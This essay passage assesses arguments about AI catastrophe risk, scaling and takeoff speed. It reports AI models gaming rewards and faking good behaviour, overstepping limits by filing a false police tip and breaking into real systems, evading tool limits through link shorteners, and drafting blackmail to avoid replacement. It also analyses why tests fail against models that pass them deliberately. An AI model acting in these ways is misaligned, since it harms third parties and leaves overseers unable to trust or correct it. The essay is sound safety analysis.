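Cotra wrote before anyone could test much of this. Developers now have several years of experience with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. Faulty tests like those in the example above have turned out to be common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month that April. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems that included opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and faulty settings.

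Two months earlier, staff had noticed something close to the training game in Claude Mythos Preview, then in training. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. It had apparently learned that somebody would judge its work, though nothing suggests it had a plan beyond getting a good score.

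MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) examined in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* whether such cheating stays confined to the tasks where it is rewarded. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat, either through prompts or by training it on made-up documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on a selection of Anthropic's real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that the model sabotaged safety tools, and that nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

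One result supports Cotra's doubts about basic safety measures. After ordinary chat-style safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. The researchers had success when they prevented the cheating, made the safety training more varied, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. In the last case, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct disappeared. According to the technology site The Decoder, strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. So a model can learn different lessons from the same rewarded act depending on how it interprets the act, which probably has to do with the human writing it learned from.

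The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to much worse conduct in a realistic setting. It cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers gave the model information on how to cheat. They could also detect the model's misconduct, whereas Cotra's Alex would pass every test.

Researchers at OpenAI have designed a more direct test of whether a model tries to please its graders. They train two copies of the same model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents imply that graders prefer a certain behaviour, and the other's imply that they prefer the opposite. A model that aims only to do the task should behave much the same in both versions, while a reward-seeker should follow whatever it believes the grader wants. The researchers avoid describing the grader in a prompt because models can distrust what prompts tell them. Developers can use this method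 to measure the central step of Cotra's argument in each new model.

### Unintended actions on real websites

In 2026 misbehaviour also affected people outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

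The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how the model found a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The tip was sent on 18 July and was marked as spam, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports another case, in which the company's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department.

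Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's description of a model that gets stuck on a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards finished tasks. The police tip fits this explanation less well, since Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

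Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than a series of earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of them. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had connected them to the open internet. But when researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also notes that the models never strayed from their assigned exercises, tried to hide evidence or coordinated with other agents, and that they sometimes tried to stop the task.

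It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as bad as its four incidents. But the British testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards, opened internet access and asked the model to break into a simulated network, while most of the 481 million transcripts involved none of this. The search could also have missed cases, as an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident.

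These events are good evidence for the middle of Cotra's argument, because they show that models trained to succeed at tasks sometimes override limits their developers wanted them to respect, even when they have reason to think the harm is real. None of the incidents involved a model that pursued power for its own purposes or behaved well only until it had a chance to act, so they are poor evidence for the end of her argument. A person who had expected trained systems to do what their developers meant should raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who already accepted Cotra's reasoning has learned less, because her theory predicts that a model planning a takeover would not be caught this way.

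### Whether larger models fail more systematically

If misalignment grew with size, scaling would be dangerous in a very direct way. Few studies have measured this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting nonsensically. They had models attempt the same task repeatedly and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is

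incoherence = error due to variance ÷ total error

Incoherence is scored from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose answers scatter around the right one. Across all the tasks and leading models the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and the researchers concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

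Alex is dangerous because it pursues one aim across thousands of decisions. Today's models apparently become more erratic over long tasks, which counts somewhat against that picture. But incoherence is only the fraction of a model's error that is due to variance, so it can mislead. Suppose a small model has a total error of 10, half of it due to variance, and a larger one has a total error of 2, a fifth of it due to variance. The larger model's failures are more systematic, but its systematic error is only 1.6, compared with 5 for the small model. The measure also wouldn't detect a model that behaved well in order to pass the test, since such a model would make few errors.

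Even if larger models misbehave less often, each failure can do more damage. The false tip from Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, went into a spam folder, while Mythos 5 was able to break into real systems. The two models differ in far more than size, so they cannot establish a trend, but they illustrate why severity matters as well as frequency. Expected harm is the frequency of failures multiplied by their average severity, so it stays the same if failures become ten times rarer but ten times worse.

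### How much interpretability can explain

Cotra's argument would be much weaker if developers could check a model's aims directly. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations, and they have made progress. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made unethical choices more likely. In one test, the model acted as a company's email assistant and drafted a plan for blackmail after learning that it was about to be replaced and that the chief technology officer was having an affair.

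Auditors can sometimes find a hidden aim too. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to exploit biases in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Four teams investigated the original without knowing its objective. Three discovered it by examining the model's internal features, behaviour and training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This is encouraging for a developer with full access, but the teams were looking for a single aim that humans had planted. An aim that arose by itself in a larger model might be harder to recognise.

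These methods explain parts of a frontier model's behaviour but fall well short of listing its aims. A month after the July disclosures, Anthropic had complete access to the models involved but still could not say how far they had realised that they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. It planned to find out by rerunning the models in altered situations and inspecting their internal states. Its general case for safety is also indirect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, claims that the company's models had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, citing evidence that includes experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and tests before release. That may well be adequate for current models, but Alex could have supplied the same sort of evidence.

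### What the opacity should be compared with

Suppose, then, that trained systems are opaque and that this makes them more dangerous. The belief in scaling raises an estimate only if AGI built in some other way would be easier to understand. If *s* is the probability that AGI comes from scaling, then

estimate given AGI = *s* × risk with scaling + (1 − *s*) × risk without scaling

and a change in *s* moves the estimate by that change multiplied by the difference between the two risks. When the risks are equal, the belief changes nothing, however high they are.

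A hand-designed system could be easier to understand, because its goal would be written somewhere in the code. Readable code doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic found that faults in its training software had caused some runs to accidentally train on a model's chain of thought, which the company tries hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. But engineers could trace the faults to particular settings and correct them, which nobody can do with a bad motive spread over billions of parameters.

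Few of the alternatives to scaling would produce systems that are designed rather than trained. Even the weak form of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers invent one component after another, relies on components that learn, as would most brain-like designs. A new learning algorithm would also produce parameters that nobody wrote. The resulting systems might be harder to understand at first than scaled-up versions of current networks, which would be fairly similar to the ones researchers have spent years developing tools to study.

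Suppose, for illustration, that learned systems of any kind carry a 15% risk of catastrophe and hand-designed ones 5%, and that someone's probability that scaling will produce AGI rises from 40% to 90%. If they think AGI produced some other way would have an 80% chance of being hand-designed, their estimate of catastrophe rises from 10.2% to 14.2%. If they give hand design only a 10% chance, it rises from 14.4% to 14.9%. The second case seems closer to what most researchers would now expect, so the opacity of learned systems should barely change their estimates as they become more confident in scaling, although it may be a large part of why those estimates are high.

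The worry also long predates large language models. Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in 2000, when it was trying to build AGI, to persuade its staff that they should perhaps stop. The conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on today's poor understanding of AI as well as on today's techniques, and a new algorithm would not by itself improve that understanding.

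### Testing and retraining

A defender of trained systems can reply that developers don't need to understand a machine completely to make it safe, as long as it is easy to test and correct. They can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and observe the difference. If they dislike a behaviour, they can train it away without knowing which parameters caused it. When Mythos Preview began writing notes to imaginary reviewers, Anthropic went back to a copy from before the habit appeared, repaired the tasks and continued, losing three days of training.

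This is a good reply where failures are visible, and it explains why such an untidy process produces useful models. Testing is less valuable against a model that behaves well in order to pass. Suppose 10% of the models that training could produce are secretly misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a safety test 90% of the time. If misaligned models pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to under 4%. If they understand the test and pass 99% of the time, a pass raises it to almost 11%. Repeated retraining makes the problem worse if it removes only the misbehaviour that developers can detect. A test that a model cannot recognise, or one that examines its internal workings, is therefore worth more than many additional ordinary tests.

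Testing has also become riskier. The cybersecurity incidents happened during evaluations, with safeguards deliberately reduced so that testers could measure what the models could do. A realistic test of a powerful agent needs conditions close to the real world, where mistakes affect real people. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and Bot Mutiny reports the company's admission that alignment training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term. Offline tests are safer but less like the conditions in which people will use the models.

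## How far progress from scale is gradual and predictable

Developers can prepare a safety test in time only if they have some idea of what their next model will be able to do. Loss falls very regularly as compute grows, but scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast, and dangerous behaviour is harder still. Someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis may lower their estimate of catastrophe because they think the trend in loss gives them a very good idea of what the next model will be able to do.

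### Forecasts of loss

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers predicted this loss accurately by fitting a scaling law to small models trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Forecasting loss by date is less reliable than forecasting it from the size of a training run. A straight line fitted to OpenAI's losses up to February 2026 would have missed most of the steep fall that followed. A company with a scaling law can predict the loss from a bigger run of the same recipe, but an outsider also has to guess when the company will pay for that run and how the recipe will have changed by then.

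OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But the same report describes a task, "hindsight neglect", on which extrapolation failed. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Performance had been getting worse as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

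### The dispute over emergent abilities

A year earlier, Wei, Tay and colleagues had argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such surprises were a general feature of scaling. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. On one test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose sharply. If useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones presumably can too.

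Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

probability of a right answer = p^10

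| Accuracy per token | Average number of right tokens | Answers that count as right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If an answer is ten tokens long, every token must be right, and errors are independent, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per token still fails almost nine times in ten. Improving from 80% to 99% per token then raises its success rate from 11% to 90%. The ability grows throughout, and a test that gave partial credit would show it. When Schaeffer's group scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jumps turned into fairly smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

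This explanation did not end the argument. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still discusses whether emergent abilities exist and describes them as difficult to foresee from smaller models. The harsh scoring rule is also sometimes the one that matters. A cyberattack with ten steps fails if any step fails, so its targets would experience the jump from 11% to 90% even though the attacker's skill had grown gradually. Schaeffer's group offers developers a way to foresee such a jump, provided they measure the steps separately and know which steps the attack needs.

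### Predicting scores from compute

Later research suggests that OpenAI's programming forecast was better than one should usually expect. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task scores change as pretraining loss falls. The scores followed a linear trend closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

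Performance is easier to predict from scale when one team controls the whole process. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. Different developers' models are harder to compare, partly because training after pretraining can change a model's scores a lot without changing pretraining compute. This problem probably gets worse as reinforcement learning takes up more of total training compute.

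Averaging accounts for some of the difficulty of predicting progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that scores averaged over many fields rise smoothly, while single tasks may improve, level off or get worse. Average loss also hides detail, because it merges a model's errors on thousands of different tokens into one number. In the paper, a neural network trained to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens outperformed the usual S-shaped formulas by 44% across 66 tasks. So some results look unpredictable because forecasters have discarded information. Developers can recover it more easily than outsiders, who seldom see token-level losses.

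### METR's time horizons

The most influential trend in what models can do in practice comes from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, on which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs each model six times on every task, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate as tasks get longer and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. It is also an average over uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

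METR found that an exponential curve fits the growth of these horizons much better than a straight line. On its January 2026 set of tasks, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. Those tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models were soon approaching that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

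This record supports the view that progress is gradual, at least broadly. 2025 was a good opportunity for a leap, because companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4. The LessWrong author ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

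A smooth trend can still produce a poor forecast, as Ajeya Cotra found when she tried to predict the horizon at the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 by December. She guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Seven weeks later she considered this much too conservative, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. The working week in the November update is at the top of her range, though METR measured it on different tasks. Cotra was right about the shape of the curve but underestimated its speed. From five hours, doubling a little less than twice a year gives under 20 hours after twelve months, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 50.

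The individual measurements are also noisy. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by only a little over four months.

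METR's chart of AI time horizons can show a straight line even if some doublings took larger gains in ability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AIs that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for a model. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

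### Work that a computer cannot check

A program can mark the answers to most of METR's original tasks, but the November update also included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

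The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between models' time horizons in METR's data and in real work is enormous. Naam compares horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's data gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models, which is the fairer test. Naam also discusses the objection that real work includes some impossible tasks, which would shorten the measured horizon of even a perfect worker. But a thirtyfold difference is large, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

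The horizon that matters for catastrophe depends on the danger. An attacker finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, so METR's checkable tasks are probably a reasonable guide to hacking. Running an AI company's research, or keeping control of a country, would take a lot of judgement. The trend for those abilities is shorter, and forecasters know less about where it is heading.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

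While time horizons grew steadily, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the same standard setup, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

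Models may have had part of this ability before the test could show it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. In September, a similar setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Even in the standard setup, its score ranged from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum.

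The ten-token example shows why the later gains were hard to foresee from the March scores. Any accuracy per token up to about 63% produces a total score below 1%, so a score that low could come from a model that gets almost every token wrong or from one that gets most of them right. ARC-AGI-3 has a different scoring rule, but it probably behaves somewhat similarly, because a player who misunderstands an early level will usually do badly on later ones. The scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models also got much better at something within eight months. In the ten-token case, going from a score of 1% to 70.3% requires raising accuracy per token from about 63% to about 96.5%, which cuts the error rate per token from 37% to 3.5%.

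Scores can also rise quickly from a higher starting point. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the contest for the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

### Forecasts of dangerous behaviour

Researchers can forecast whether a model could break into a bank about as well or as badly as they can forecast other scores. No established scaling law predicts whether it would do so unprompted. The study of incoherence by Hägele and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size, and nobody could have predicted from compute or loss that Claude Haiku 4.5 would send the police a false tip.

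Some research predicts rare misbehaviour within a single model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each of a limited number of test questions was to draw out a harmful response. They then extrapolated from the worst cases to forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many questions. The method is useful to a company about to release a model to millions of people, but it does not forecast how the next, larger model will behave.

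Researchers have had more success predicting what kinds of misbehaviour will occur. In 2022 Cotra described a model that works out what its graders want and tailors its behaviour to them, and in 2026 Mythos Preview wrote notes to an imaginary reviewer. But she could not say at what model size this behaviour would start or how common it would be, which a developer would need to know to have a safeguard ready.

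### Why gradual progress should lower the risk

If abilities grow gradually, a dangerous one should first appear in a model that is too weak to use it well. If a model completes only 11% of the ten-step attacks it attempts, some of its failures will attract attention. Developers can then study the problem before a stronger model makes it serious, and can build tests for abilities they expect within a year or two. A model that people already have reason to trust can also help check its successor. If the successor is only slightly more capable, the older model has a fair chance of noticing the successor's mistakes or deceptions.

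Google DeepMind has built much of its safety plan on this reasoning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. They concede that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

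Under this assumption, the researchers can test their methods on each new model and correct mistaken beliefs as they go. They also need safeguards only against what could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not against an arbitrarily powerful AI. For misuse, they set thresholds at which an ability would become dangerous, tie these to test scores, and forecast when a model will cross them to decide when the safeguards have to be ready. They intend to use AI to help supervise systems that people can no longer supervise unaided.

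The evidence on time horizons supports continuity in general capabilities reasonably well. Forecasts for a particular threshold are weaker because they depend on individual scores of the kind that Lourie and colleagues found unreliable. A cautious developer would set the threshold well below the dangerous level to allow for forecasting error.

On 23 September, before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Evaluators can make such judgements more confidently when a model improves on a familiar system than when it is unlike any before it. METR still relied partly on information that Anthropic chose to provide.

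How far all this should lower an estimate depends on several things going right in turn. Let *a* be the probability that a danger appears in a weaker model first, *b* the probability that developers then recognise it, and *c* the probability that they respond in time with something that works. If a failure at any point leaves the danger as it was,

risk with warnings = risk without warnings × (1 − a × b × c)

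Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk without warnings is 20%, and that *a*, *b* and *c* are 80%, 70% and 50%. Their product is 0.28, so the risk falls to 14.4%. If *c*, the chance that developers respond well, is only 10%, the risk falls only to 18.9%. Raising *a* to 100%, which would make progress perfectly gradual, would then lower it only to 18.6%. Smooth scaling therefore gives little reassurance to someone who expects companies to ignore warnings.

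### Smooth curves that rise quickly

Shah and colleagues say they do not assume any limit on the rate of progress in calendar time. Continuity relates abilities to compute and research effort, so abilities grow faster when those inputs do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

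Faster progress leaves less warning time, even if the curve on METR's chart looks equally smooth. Suppose a danger first becomes visible in models with a 40-hour horizon and becomes severe at 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, developers have three years between the first sign and the severe danger. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they have 20 months, and if the pace doubles again, they have ten.

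DeepMind's researchers try to allow for this by choosing safeguards that they can quickly add to existing training methods, and by preparing for AI to take over more of the safety work. That should help with technical fixes, but laws and international agreements would still lag behind.

### Jumps that an average conceals

A slow, smooth rise in average capability can hide a sudden change in one ability. If an index averages a model's scores on 50 skills, and one of them, such as designing a pathogen, goes from 0% to 100% between two models, that jump adds only two points to the index. DeepMind's assumption allows for this because it concerns general capabilities. Testing each dangerous skill separately can reveal such jumps, but only in the skills somebody has thought to test.

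A model's behaviour could change more abruptly than its skills. Suppose a model would try to seize control only if it had at least a 50% chance of success, and that this chance rises smoothly from 10% to 60% over five generations, passing 50% only in the last. The first four generations would behave well, and the fifth would try to seize control. Testing the earlier models more often would not help, because their chance of success would be too low for them to try.

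The usual reply is that early models would be bad at this kind of calculation. Some would overestimate their chances or hide their intentions clumsily, and developers would catch them. If progress is gradual, this seems likely to give people at least some warning, and more than they would get if the first model to scheme were already fully capable of it.

### Acting on a warning

The warning sign also has to reach someone willing to act on it. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's study by saying the information could accelerate other developers. That may be a good reason, but it means governments have to trust the clearest warning so far about automated AI research without seeing all the evidence. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Even the people who saw the evidence found it inconclusive, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

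Gradual progress can make people slower to respond. Each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, which caused no disaster, so stopping may never seem obviously necessary. A company that would refuse to deploy a model ten times as capable as its current one might accept the same increase in five steps, particularly if a competitor has already taken the next step. A company can set capability thresholds in advance to prevent this, but they can work only if it keeps to them when a model reaches them.

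## The need for large amounts of computing power

If the scaling hypothesis is true, companies need large amounts of compute to build powerful AI. Outsiders can see and count compute, so they could more easily hold a company to its safety thresholds. Someone who accepts the hypothesis may lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe because developers will have little spare compute for a sudden jump in capabilities, few organisations can afford to take part, and governments can find and regulate data centres and chips. All of this assumes that progress will still depend on compute once AI does much of the research.

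### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is existing computing power that is not yet used for AI but that a new method could use immediately. Suppose a company discovers a method that needs only 1% of the compute it already owns. That same day, it can run 100 copies of the method or start a training run 100 times larger. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Crox found, a hundredfold increase takes almost two years. If the method needed 80% of the company's compute, the company could scale it up only 1.25-fold, which is about five weeks of growth at that rate.

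If AGI comes from scaling, developers will probably reach it when they can barely afford the training run, because they already train models about as large as their budgets allow. Someone who expects AGI to come from an undiscovered algorithm, as the researcher Steven Byrnes does, has more reason to worry, because chips will keep accumulating until somebody finds it.

But a developer with barely enough compute to train AGI may still have plenty to run it. Tom Davidson, who updated Cotra's biological anchors model, gives an example in which training takes 10^32 calculations over four months. That requires chips that together perform about 10^25 calculations per second. If each copy of the AGI needs 10^16 calculations per second, a tenth of those chips can run about 100 million copies. Davidson estimates that this many copies, working as AI researchers, could double the efficiency of AI software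 in about a month. A believer in scaling should therefore expect AGI to be very expensive to train but to run in large numbers soon afterwards.

### Altman's case for early AGI

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He thought an early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave less of a compute overhang, so takeoff would probably be slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe.

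This argument depends on four premises. The first is that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one, mainly for the reasons that make gradual progress safer in general. The second is that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all Western and most openly concerned about safety, and they needed so much compute that they were easy to identify. If AGI came decades later, there might be more competitors, and cheap hardware might let some of them work unnoticed.

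The third premise, familiar from the debate about early safety work, is that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. The last is that people can get through even a slow takeoff safely. For example, developers might agree to slow down when a test reveals a dangerous ability, or they might align stronger models with help from models too weak to be dangerous.

Early AGI has no advantage in itself. An equally slow takeoff that started in 2050 would be better, because people would also have the decades before it to prepare. Altman's argument works only if moving faster now makes takeoff longer. If it brings AGI forward by a year and lengthens takeoff by six months, the gain offsets the loss when a month of takeoff is worth two ordinary months of preparation. If it doesn't lengthen takeoff, people have one less year to prepare.

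A serious objection to the premise about overhang is that if companies can still increase their spending steeply, AGI that arrives soon will have a lot of room to expand. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute. Chip factories take years to build, but a rich company can outbid other users for existing chips. In Davidson's model, takeoffs of less than a year depend heavily on companies using a larger share of the world's chips for training.

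Altman's claim is stronger as an argument against a complete pause than against a slowdown. If developers stopped for ten years while chipmakers kept improving their hardware at the rate Cotra assumed in 2020, the same budget would buy 16 times as much compute when development resumed. If developers continued at a slower pace, they would use much of the new hardware as it appeared, so the overhang would grow less.

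Another objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. A company can decide to train its next model sooner, but how fast abilities rise afterwards depends mostly on the technology and on what competitors do. Altman's strategy therefore certainly reduces the time available to prepare, but may not produce a slower takeoff. Someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis can think a large overhang is unlikely without concluding that companies should hurry.

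### Continuous takeoff within a few years

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for continuous takeoff in 2018. He argued that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and that an AI slightly worse than AGI would be almost as useful, so weaker systems should transform the economy before AGI exists. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever experienced.

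The main argument against this view is that humans can do science and chimpanzees cannot, although their brains are not very different. If AI improves in the same way, a system just below human level might be of little use, and the next one might transform the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as they can. He admits that nuclear weapons are a historical exception to gradual technological progress. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

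Davidson's model gives this picture numbers. Cotra's framework had treated algorithmic progress as steady. Davidson let investment rise as AI became more useful, and let AI do a growing part of the research. His measure of takeoff is the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. His probabilities depended strongly on how much compute AGI would require in total, measured with the algorithms of 2020:

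| Length of takeoff | Probability if AGI needs about 10^36 calculations | Probability if it needs about 10^31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

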